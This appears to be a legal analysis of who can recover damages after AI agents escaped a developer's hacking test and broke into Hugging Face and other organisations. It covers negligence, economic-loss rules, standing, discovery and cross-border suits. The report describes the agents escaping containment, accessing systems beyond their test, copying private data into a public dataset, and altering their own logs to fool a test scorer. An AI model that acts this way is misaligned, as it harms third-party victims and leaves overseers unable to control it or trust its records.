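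Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, several weeks before the Hugging Face breach. It asks for an injunction, damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation, and its claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit is about a released product, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children and others while concealing its risks. As far as public reports show, no court had granted the injunction by early December. Even if a court did, the injunction might not affect internal tests.

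The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, has its own inquiry. As far as public reports show, the inquiry had not led to a public case over an escape by early December. The commission can act against practices that cause consumers substantial injury they cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. But in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the commission's quickest way to recover money for victims. Victims cannot sue under the commission's statute themselves.

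The European Commission's AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but victims would receive none of that money.

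Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act applies. The act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI could argue that it never meant to test in the real world. The Commission could reply that an exemption for laboratory work should not cover agents that escaped.

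### Immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure

Some proposals would offer developers protection from private suits in exchange for concessions. Haykel describes a "carrot" of immunity from liability for a developer that accepts outside audits and discloses how it works. A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to say as little as possible, so immunity might produce the openness that Bonta's subpoena reportedly did not. The aim is to prevent harm, whereas a lawsuit starts only after someone has been hurt.

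Supporters can add that good safeguards sometimes fail. Haykel cites Operator, an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his authorisation, although OpenAI had built it to ask before making purchases. If care cannot prevent every accident, a developer may want assurance that a court will not later call its best efforts careless. Ohio has offered similar protection for data breaches since 2018. A company sued in tort there over a breach of personal information has a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework.

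Ohio's law works because there were established security frameworks to choose from. No equivalent exists yet for AI containment, so a similar law for AI would have to rely on standards that might soon be outdated. Audits of a written policy can also miss whether staff follow it. An auditor who read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in June might well have approved it while on-call staff were deciding to let a hacking test continue. A law that granted immunity for having a good policy would have protected OpenAI, but it might not have if it also required the company to follow that policy.

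A more basic objection is that the victim is not a party to the bargain. The developer gets protection and the government gets information, while Services Australia or RubyGems pays for the damage. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional safety violation to a confidential NASA scheme can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, but the scheme does not stop an injured passenger from suing. A similar rule for AI could waive fines for developers that reported escapes quickly and still let victims seek compensation.

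Two of the best-known American proposals would have little effect on escapes. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers under government supervision, and that certified developers be protected from tort claims over misuse by their customers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill, would protect developers that publish certain technical information when professionals such as doctors use their products and harm results. Neither situation matches the entry into Hugging Face, since no customer misused the agents and no professional was using them.

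### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

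For victims, the wording on state law may matter more than anything else in the bill. Negligence, public nuisance, the Unfair Competition Law and section 502 are state law, and only the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is federal. A bill can also block tort claims without mentioning them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The Supreme Court rejected his claims because federal regulators had approved the device and Congress had barred states from adding "requirements", which the court read to include duties under tort law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court allowed a claim over a drug with a federally approved label, since the drug statute had no such clause. If Congress overrode state "requirements" on frontier safety, OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's negligence claim was barred too. A sentence expressly preserving tort claims would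 make that argument much harder.

The usual reason for a federal law overriding state law is that developers would otherwise face 50 sets of rules for the same model. That reason applies better to detailed safety statutes than to the general duty to take reasonable care, which companies in every other industry already operate under. California Attorney General Bonta has opposed this kind of federal law before. In 2025 he wrote to congressional leaders against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, arguing that states could respond flexibly to a fast-changing technology. The Senate removed the ban that July.

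Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also opposes a general exemption for developers. His opposition carries some weight because the Trump administration is otherwise hostile to state regulation of AI. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A person can consistently support preventing states from writing AI rules and still oppose excusing developers from paying for damage.

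### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would expand victims' rights by treating AI systems as products and creating a federal right to sue their developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or selling a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could bring claims, and states could still pass stronger laws. As far as public reports show, Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

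Supporters of the bill expect liability to make companies design safer products, and a federal right to sue would spare victims some of the disagreement among state courts about whether software is a product. The bill also counts financial injury as a harm, which would help a business that had lost money without suffering physical damage. Developers can object that the bill would add federal suits without replacing state ones.

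The senators had chatbots and their users in mind, particularly children. If an agent escaped from a test, the act would have the same weaknesses as existing products liability law.

### Rules set beforehand

Ramakrishnan supports negligence liability but argues that liability after the event cannot replace rules set beforehand. The escapes of 2026 give several reasons to agree with him. A developer that expects an escape to go undetected has less reason to fear a lawsuit. An agent that shut down a power grid could cause more damage than any developer could pay for. Courts are slow, so developers may run many more tests before a court rules on an escape.

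A regulator may know less about containment than the engineers do, and a detailed rule could be obsolete within a year. But a lawmaker can require that someone watch a hacking test, stop it when an agent gets out, and report the escape within three days, without understanding how the model works internally. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to stop the test and report the escape in late May, more than six weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face.

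## Which losses a victim can recover

A company can prove that a developer was careless and still recover nothing, because courts do not award damages for every kind of harm. When an agent breaks into computers, the victim mostly suffers investigation costs, downtime, exposed data and lost business. Judges developed tort law around physical injury and property damage, and they are much more reluctant to award damages when neither has occurred.

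People who think OpenAI should be liable for its agents disagree about which of these losses it should pay for. Porcaro thinks courts could extend strict liability to cover stolen data, while Ramakrishnan would expand negligence liability instead.

### The gas leak at Porter Ranch

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's own body or property. Under American negligence law, a claimant generally cannot recover it. California's leading case on this rule involved a gas leak.

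In October 2015, natural gas began leaking from an underground storage facility beside Porter Ranch, a Los Angeles suburb of about 30,000 people. The leak lasted four months, and about 15,000 people moved out. Local businesses lost customers, and one contractor's business fell by a quarter. The businesses sued the gas company for negligence, but none of the named claimants alleged injury or property damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), Justice Cuéllar wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the company had no duty to protect the businesses from purely financial losses.

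Cuéllar's main reason was that he could not find a sensible limit on who could recover. The claimants wanted to include every business within five miles of the leak, but he saw no good reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away and refuse one 5.1 miles away, or to ignore a supplier ten miles away and the staff who lost wages. The losses also had no clear end, since the businesses said that trade would never fully return.

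Another reason was that a business knows roughly what it earns and can insure against losing it, while an insurer can hardly price a policy that covers a whole town's lost profits. Cuéllar also worried that if the gas company had to pay for trade lost when residents left, it would have a reason to keep the evacuation small, perhaps by withholding information from officials. He admitted that the rule was unfair to some people and called it the "least-worst" one available.

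Claimants whose property was damaged can recover the financial losses that follow from that damage, but no other financial losses. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor cut the power cable to a steelworks, which ruined the metal in a furnace. The steelworks recovered £368 for the metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on it, but not the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches if the power had stayed on.

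### Does the rule fit an escaped agent?

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, OpenAI would surely rely on the gas leak case. Hugging Face's best answer is that it was harmed directly. OpenAI's agents were inside its servers, whereas the Porter Ranch businesses suffered because their customers left. It is also easier to draw a line between who can recover and who cannot after a break-in than after a gas leak, because a company can usually tell from its logs whether an agent entered its computers. Cuéllar left room for this argument in a footnote, where he declined to say whether the same line-drawing problems exist in cyberspace.

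His argument about insurance applies quite well to break-ins, since cyber policies routinely pay for downtime. His argument about evacuations applies only partly. A developer that had to pay for every hour a victim stayed offline would have a reason to play down a break-in or report it late, but a victim that detects the intruder itself, as Hugging Face did, can decide on its own when to shut down.

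A more important difference is that the gas company still had a great deal to pay, whereas financial losses may be the only losses after a break-in. By the company's own account, about 50,000 other claimants alleged property damage, it had spent some $450 million on remedial measures, and it had agreed to pay $120 million in a settlement with local authorities. The rule that reduced the gas company's liability could leave an AI developer with nothing to pay.

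### The exceptions

California's main exception is for a "special relationship", where the defendant was carrying out a transaction meant to benefit the claimant. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a notary botched a will and had to compensate the woman who should have inherited. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder who finished late, even though the landlord had hired him. OpenAI did not run its hacking test for Hugging Face's benefit, so this exception probably does not apply.

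Courts have made a few other exceptions. Commercial fishermen can recover when an oil spill kills the fish, but the courts that allowed this relied on maritime tradition. New Jersey has a broader exception. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a fire in a rail yard closed an airport terminal for 12 hours. The state's Supreme Court let an airline sue for its lost income because it belonged to an identifiable group that the railway should have known was at risk. Hugging Face could argue that agents looking for a benchmark's answers were likely to attack a platform that stored them. But almost no other state has adopted New Jersey's rule, and Cuéllar refused to.

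Pennsylvania law may be more promising for victims. Thieves stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees of the medical centre UPMC and used some of it to file false tax returns. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) that the employees could sue for purely financial losses because their employer's duty to protect the data did not come from a contract. Any duty OpenAI owed to a stranger would meet that condition, since the two have no contract. But the stranger would still have to establish that OpenAI owed a duty, and UPMC's duty came from having collected and stored the employees' data.

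California courts have been less willing to compensate people whose data leaks. In *Moore v. Centrelake* (2022), patients sued a medical group after a breach, and a state appeals court rejected their negligence claim. The law firm Severson & Werson explains that the patients had a contract with the group and that their complaint was, in substance, that it had broken its promises. That reasoning would not protect a developer from a claim by a stranger who had no contract with it, though the gas leak case still might.

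### Are damaged data and servers property?

Hugging Face could avoid the rule by showing that the agents damaged its property. The ordinary duty of care would then apply, and Hugging Face could also claim for trade it lost because of the damage.

The victim can reasonably argue that its servers were injured. Intel lost *Intel v. Hamidi* because Hamidi's emails had not impaired its computers, which implies that impairing a computer does injure it. A company that has to take a machine out of service, wipe it and rebuild it has lost the use of its property for a time. OpenAI could answer that every component still works, so nothing physical happened to the machine.

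Courts have issued conflicting rulings on data. They have allowed claims for deliberately taking or keeping an internet domain name (*Kremen v. Cohen*, 2003, applying California law) and electronic records (*Thyroff v. Nationwide*, 2007, in New York), but those cases did not involve careless damage. In *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeals court held that a company whose database had crashed had not suffered a "direct physical loss" under its insurance policy, because information has no material existence. An insurance policy and a tort rule can define damage differently, so neither line of cases settles whether a victim can recover for data damaged through carelessness.

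The argument works better for some victims than for others. The German wiki's owner can say that the agents' edits damaged the wiki's existing content. Services Australia would struggle to make the same claim, because an agent that only reads or copies a file leaves the original intact.

### Ramakrishnan's "remedial black hole"

Ramakrishnan calls a case a "remedial black hole" when almost everyone would think the victim deserved compensation but negligence law gives none. Examples include fraud and intrusion by an AI agent. In another example, a shop's AI system for detaining suspected thieves locks in an innocent customer. The customer may have no claim against a developer that failed to test the system, because most courts recognise no duty to avoid *carelessly* imprisoning someone. Unlike bodies and property, which the law protects even against carelessness, money and liberty are mostly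 protected only against deliberate wrongs, and when software causes the harm, there may be no human who acted deliberately.

He proposes a duty of care that would fill these gaps. It would cover agent conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. The developer would be liable only if it was careless, so this is not strict liability. He frames the duty around released agents, but his discussion of fraud also mentions a developer that loses control of a model, which describes an escape.

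He gives several reasons why courts could take this step:

- Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, partly for the protection of potential victims.
- Courts have created new torts before when the law fell behind ordinary moral views, as they did for invasion of privacy.
- They are more willing to protect people from financial loss when one side depends heavily on the other's care.
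- A developer made the agent and its tendency to misbehave, so it is closer to the wrong than someone who merely made the wrong possible.

The last reason seems strongest for break-ins. The point about dependence fits someone deceived by a chatbot better than Hugging Face, which had security staff and was not relying on OpenAI. The promises are also a weak basis for a duty, since few victims will have known about them.

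Ramakrishnan deliberately limits the duty to cases where the agent itself does something seriously wrong. A general duty not to help others commit fraud would allow claims against a programming teacher whose student later turned to online crime. A general duty to avoid causing distress might allow users to sue a developer for retiring a chatbot they had grown attached to.

### Would it allow too many claims?

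In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make accountants pay a lender that had relied on their careless audit. He gave the classic warning against "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

Ramakrishnan's duty limits the kind of conduct that can lead to a claim, but does not by itself determine who can sue over it. For fraud, the fairly obvious plaintiff is the person the agent deceived. A break-in, however, can harm the owner of the server, its customers, their customers and so on. If courts took the whole of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as their model, they might import its civil remedy for anyone who suffers damage or loss, and Cardozo's problem would return.

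Another option is to follow California's section 502 and let only an owner or lessee sue. The number of claimants would then depend on how many systems the agent entered. That number might be large if the agent poisoned a popular software package, but a court could determine it. To address Cardozo's point about time, courts could award the cost of investigation and repair and the income lost while systems were down, but not the value of customers who never came back.

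With those limits, the fear of endless claims is a good reason not to extend the duty to everyone who lost money, but not a good reason to reject it altogether. A cautious judge might well also object that a change this large belongs to legislatures, as Cuéllar did about the gas leak.

### People whose data an agent exposed

Individuals face a further obstacle in US federal courts, which can hear only claimants who have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had compared only first and last names and marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, found out when a dealer refused to sell him a car.

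TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of these people to other businesses, and the court held that they had standing on the main claim. The other 6,332 lacked standing because no business had received their files in the period covered by the suit. The court compared those files to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. It accepted that a serious and imminent risk of future harm can justify an injunction, but that risk alone is not enough for damages.

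A hacked company can usually show a concrete injury, because spending or losing money always counts as one. Whether individuals can do so depends on what happened to their data. The court listed disclosure of private information among the harms that can count, which would help the ChatGPT users whose images leaked. People whose addresses the agents allegedly reached but did not publish would have a harder case. OpenAI could argue that their data resembles the letter in the drawer because it went no further than the company's own logs.

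Lower courts disagree about whether victims can sue over stolen data that nobody has yet misused. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), hackers had stolen the driving licence numbers of nearly three million people. The federal appeals court allowed damages claims only by those whose numbers had appeared on the dark web, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2025). It would also have accepted a risk of identity theft above 33 per cent if the theft was imminent. Meal argues in *Time for SCOTUS to Step In* that the threshold should be 50 per cent, and that driving licence numbers are hardly private because people routinely show them to bartenders.

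An escaped agent may create less risk than a thief, because it usually has no plan to sell what it takes. But it can leave data where thieves can find it, as OpenAI's agents did when they copied private test data into a public dataset.

Even a victim of actual fraud may lack standing to sue in federal court. More than four years after a ransomware attack on a Puerto Rico hospital, a patient discovered that someone had opened a phone account in her name. Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026) reports that the court accepted the account as an injury but found no plausible link to the attack.

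*Standing and Privacy Harms* (Solove and Citron, 2021) argues that *TransUnion* undermines many privacy laws by taking away the private suits that enforce them. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) points out that the constitutional limit applies only to federal courts, so claimants can avoid it by suing in state court. LASST and California both sued OpenAI in state court. A developer can often move a large class action to federal court, but if it then shows that the claimants lack standing, the judge will normally have to send the case back to state court.

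State courts have their own requirements, and a negligence claimant still needs a loss that the law recognises. Some privacy statutes require less. According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy, California's Supreme Court decided this year that a claim under the state's medical privacy law requires a significant risk that someone gained unauthorised access to the records or used them, not proof that anyone viewed them. That could matter after an agent escapes, because perhaps only software has read the file. But such claims are usually against the organisation that held the records, not the intruder.

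### One break-in and four claimants

Suppose an agent escapes from a hacking test and breaks into a California company that hosts online shops. The agent corrupts some servers and copies customer records, and the company shuts down for three days.

- **The host** loses $2 million. It spends $400,000 on repairing servers and restoring data, and $600,000 on investigators. It also loses $700,000 in trade while it repairs the damaged servers, and $300,000 because it keeps undamaged ones offline as a precaution.
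- **A shoe shop** that sells only through the host loses $60,000 in profit. The agent did not touch the shop's own data.
- **A shopper** whose email address and password the agent copied spends $240 on a year of credit monitoring. Nobody has misused her details so far.
- **A courier** that delivers the shop's parcels loses $8,000 in profit.

The table shows what each victim might recover from the developer. It assumes that the victim can prove everything else, including that the developer was careless (for negligence), that hacking tests are abnormally dangerous (for strict liability), and that the access was knowing or intentional (for the misuse statutes). The EU column assumes that the same events happened in Europe and that the new directive covers the model.

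| Claimant and loss | Negligence | Strict liability | Computer misuse statutes | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host, $2 million | About $1.1 million if corrupted servers count as damaged property, otherwise probably nothing | The same | Up to $2 million | Nothing, because it is a company |
| Shoe shop, $60,000 | Probably nothing | Nothing | Possibly $60,000 under the federal act | Nothing |
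| Shopper, $240 | Probably nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing, unless the leak caused a medically recognised illness |
| Courier, $8,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing | Nothing |

The host's $1.1 million consists of the repairs and the trade it lost while making them. *Spartan Steel* suggests that the host would not recover the other $300,000 in lost trade. It has a better argument for recovering the investigators' fees, since it had to find out which servers the agent had damaged before it could repair them. Under Ramakrishnan's duty, a court could award the full $2 million without deciding whether data is property.

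The shoe shop is in much the same position as the claimant in *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship could not use it for two weeks. The Supreme Court refused the company damages because the propeller belonged to someone else. The shop can seek compensation under its contract with the host, but the contract may offer only a refund of a few days' fees. It could also try the federal misuse statute, which does not require a claimant to own the computer.

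The shopper has the smallest claim, but there may be many people like her. If 10,000 shoppers each spent $240, their losses would total $2.4 million, more than the host's. In a federal class action, each of them would need a concrete injury. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that a January ruling by the federal appeals court for California requires evidence of such injury, even for unnamed class members, before a damages claim can go to trial. The shoppers may do better suing the host, because California's consumer privacy law lets people sue a business whose poor security exposed certain data, including an email address with its password. The host could then try to recover from the developer what it paid the shoppers.

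Almost nobody proposes compensating the courier, but a legislature could compensate the shop without doing so. After an oil spill, California lets people recover lost profits without proving fault if they earn at least 25 per cent of their income from activities that use the damaged natural resources. A similar law for break-ins could cover any business that earns at least a quarter of its income through the hacked service. The shoe shop would qualify because it sells only through that service, but a courier with plenty of other customers would not.

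## Tracing the attack, getting the evidence and suing across borders

Unlike the hosting company in that example, a real victim does not know at first whose agent broke in and cannot yet prove what its developer did. Most of the evidence is on the developer's computers.

### From an intrusion to a name

A victim first sees odd activity in its own logs. Hugging Face suspected an AI agent partly because the attacker acted so quickly. In an interview on 2 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, spoke of 17,000 actions in four and a half days, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). His staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attacker's code, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The staff ran an open-weight model on the company's own servers instead.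 A small business might not have been able to investigate the attack this way.

A victim may know that an agent carried out the attack without knowing which developer was responsible. OpenAI's agents worked partly through accounts they had broken into, so a victim who traced the attack through its logs could easily end up at another victim. Often only the developer can connect a break-in with a particular test, and it may not be looking for a connection.

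According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the breach became public, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the next day that its own agents were involved. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face got confirmation roughly ten days after the intrusion. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder or kept quiet, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its agents' involvement.

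In California, a victim can sue a "Doe" defendant before it knows the attacker's name, then subpoena the cloud companies whose servers appear in its logs. Under the federal Stored Communications Act, a cloud company generally may not disclose the contents of a customer's files in response to a civil subpoena, but it can disclose the customer's name and connection records. If the agent had hijacked that customer's account, the victim would have to start the search again with the customer.

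Meanwhile, the time limit for suing may be running. In *Bernson v. Browning-Ferris* (1994), California's Supreme Court held that a victim who knows of the harm usually cannot delay suing until they learn who caused it. A defendant that deliberately hid its identity may lose the right to rely on the time limit, but a developer that failed to notice its agent had escaped has not deliberately hidden its identity.

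### Duties to tell the victim

Many laws require notification, but mostly from companies that lose other people's data. After a break-in at Hugging Face, those laws apply to Hugging Face rather than to the agent's developer. Newer AI statutes do apply to developers, but they require reports to public authorities, and only for sufficiently serious incidents.

| Rule | Who must report | Who receives the report |
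|---|---|---|
| State data breach laws | The breached organisation | People whose personal data leaked, and often the state attorney general |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, usually within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, within 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, without undue delay | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

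None of these rules clearly requires a developer to tell an organisation that an agent has broken into its computers.

Australia may go further. On 10 November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for cyber incidents involving agents. In the Medicare case, a report to the government would have reached the victim, which was a government agency. A private company would hear nothing unless the regulator passed the report on. Delangue wants developers to be required to disclose their agents' attacks publicly.

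A victim could also argue that late notice is itself careless. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, someone who has created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if they were not careless in creating it. But Services Australia would have to show that it lost something because OpenAI took weeks to report the Medicare access, and a court would have to extend the rule beyond physical harm.

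### Who holds the proof

The victim's server logs show what the agent did there. The developer has the instructions it gave the agent, the agent's written reasoning, the records of the test network, and the messages in which staff discussed whether to stop.

OpenAI has released more of this evidence than most defendants would. Forlini reports that OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 agent transcripts, and that they counted about 70,000 messages between agents. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their report is of limited use for proving the warnings of May and June. OpenAI's own report omits the prompt it gave the agents, which a court would want to see before deciding what the company intended.

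Some of the records may be unreliable. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked hard to fool the test's automatic scorer by altering the logs of their own actions. A victim's expert would want records from parts of the network that the agents could not change.

American courts give claimants strong tools for getting such material. During discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand documents from the other, send it written questions and examine its staff under oath. A federal judge can dismiss a complaint before discovery gets under way if it does not state a plausible case. California's state courts require less detail in the complaint and do not automatically suspend discovery while the defendant seeks dismissal. Unlike LASST, the companies whose systems Google's model entered have no published reports to draw on, so they would gain more from suing in state court.

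In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in the news publishers' copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with the users' identities removed. OpenAI objected mainly on grounds of users' privacy, which would carry little weight against a request for records of agents talking to one another during a test.

A company must keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, has issued a subpoena, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack*. A subpoena does not guarantee full answers. California alleges that OpenAI withheld information from the state's investigation.

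### Trade secrets and privilege

OpenAI would probably call some of this material a trade secret. California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless that would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people suing over a failed tyre could not get the formula for its rubber because they had not shown that they needed it to prove their claim. A victim would struggle in the same way to get a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but would seldom need them. It needs the test network's settings and the on-call staff's messages, which would be worth much less to a competitor. If some of that is sensitive too, a judge can restrict access to the victim's lawyers and experts.

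Legal privilege could block more evidence. It covers a company's confidential communications with its lawyers and, less firmly, documents it prepares for litigation. It does not cover the underlying facts, so an engineer would still have to testify about what she saw on 27 June. Hiring investigators through a lawyer does not always make their report privileged. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One, a federal court in Virginia made the bank hand over its forensic report in 2020, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. OpenAI would also find it hard to claim privilege over transcripts it has already shown to METR.

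### Does the victim need to open the black box?

Anat Lior told Axios that "courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability." But Porcaro thinks judges and juries in negligence cases might have to decipher cutting-edge research, which is partly why he prefers strict liability.

The pessimists can add that a claimant must succeed at every stage. Suppose a victim has a 50 per cent chance of identifying the developer, then a 70 per cent chance of proving carelessness, and then a 70 per cent chance of showing a loss for which courts award damages. On these invented figures, the victim would win about one time in four, so a claim can be fairly strong at each stage and still probably fail.

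Lior seems right about the model for escapes, because jurors would mostly be judging management decisions. But a victim could identify the self-driving car in her red-light example by its licence plate, which an agent that arrives through a hijacked account doesn't have. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would let a jury infer carelessness from the break-in itself, but only once the victim had found someone to sue. Strict liability has the same limit, because the victim must still prove whose agent it was.

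### Evidence under the EU directive

Courts in most of continental Europe have nothing like American discovery, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives claimants a narrower version. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and take trade secrets into account. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant who has to work through 70,000 messages between agents.

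The directive's presumptions are more generous than anything a claimant could count on in the United States. A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

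If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. An American judge can tell jurors to assume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed was unfavorable to that party, but this is a penalty for misconduct.

Businesses cannot claim under the directive, so they cannot use its evidence rules. A hobbyist whose files were corrupted by an agent could therefore get evidence that a company in Hugging Face's position might not get if it sued in the same court under national law.

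### Contractors and cloud hosts

A company harmed in one of Irregular's tests should probably sue both Irregular and the developer. If it sued only Meta, Meta could blame Irregular's configuration error. If it sued both, each would have a reason to produce evidence against the other. In California, each careless defendant is liable for all of the victim's economic losses, so the victim can collect the full sum from whichever has more money. Many other states make each defendant pay only its own share.

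A company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but California makes an exception for work with a "peculiar risk", meaning work that is likely to injure others unless someone takes special precautions. Running hacking agents with their safeguards off seems to qualify, although most of the cases involve physical injuries, often on building sites.

Cloud hosts are less promising defendants. Lior thinks they may deserve a share of liability when their choices contribute to the harm, but under current law a host has no general duty to stop customers from attacking strangers. The host may also be a victim, as Modal was when OpenAI's agent got into its systems, according to Fortune (2026). Its connection records may help a claimant more than suing it would.

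### Victims outside the United States

A foreign victim can sue OpenAI in California because a company can face any claim in the state where it is headquartered. Bot Mutiny reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco over a school shooting, though that case concerns ChatGPT, not an escaped agent.

The court can still decline to hear the case if another country's courts would be more suitable. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), Norwegian and Swedish families sued a Californian company over heart valves designed and made in the state. California's Supreme Court upheld an order halting their suits so that they could sue at home. Services Australia could argue that its case should stay in California because the witnesses and logs are in San Francisco, but much of the evidence in *Stangvik* was in California too.

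It could also sue in Australia, where the harm occurred. If it won and OpenAI refused to pay, it would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. California recognises most foreign awards of damages, but not foreign fines. Section 1782 of the federal judicial code lets a US court order a company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign case. The owner of the German wiki could use this to seek OpenAI's logs for a suit in Germany.

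Wherever the victim sues, the court must decide which country's law applies. European courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, and Australian courts apply the law of the place where the wrong happened. California courts consider which place's policies would be undermined more if its law did not apply.

The choice of law could decide a claim for purely financial loss. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to a South Australian farm. The disease never reached the neighbouring growers, but they lost their sales to Western Australia, which banned potatoes grown near the infected farm. Australia's High Court allowed the growers to recover. They would probably have lost under California's gas leak decision, so Services Australia has a good reason to argue for Australian law.

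### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Delangue has not publicly explained why his company isn't suing. The Record reports that he wrote on 21 July that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". A week later he asked OpenAI to publish complete traces of what its models had done and to provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. TechSpot (2026) describes this as a request for transparency and infrastructure instead of damages. In the CBS News interview he attributed the breach to engineers' mistakes, but said that cyberattacks must stay illegal and that companies should be accountable for their agents.

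A lack of malice would not defeat a negligence claim. A lawsuit would be the most reliable way to get the traces, some of which OpenAI has since shown to METR and Redwood.

Other explanations are conjecture. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face may be one of the unspecified "structural reasons" that LASST's founder mentioned. The chipmaker announced the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that Nvidia is known for its work with companies such as OpenAI, and Nvidia might not want a subsidiary to sue one of them. But neither Nvidia nor Hugging Face has publicly linked the purchase to the lack of a suit, and Delangue had ruled out legal action for the time being about five weeks before the announcement.

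Hugging Face also has more ordinary reasons not to sue. It might recover only part of its costs, and discovery would let OpenAI examine Hugging Face's security. OpenAI is also a customer, and that relationship may be worth more than the damages. However, the customer terms might give Hugging Face a contract claim that most other victims lack.

As far as public reports show, Hugging Face had not sued by early December. It has until about July 2028 to bring a federal computer misuse claim and until about July 2029 to bring one under California's section 502. By then, Nvidia may be the one deciding whether to sue.

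## How each rule changes what developers spend on containment

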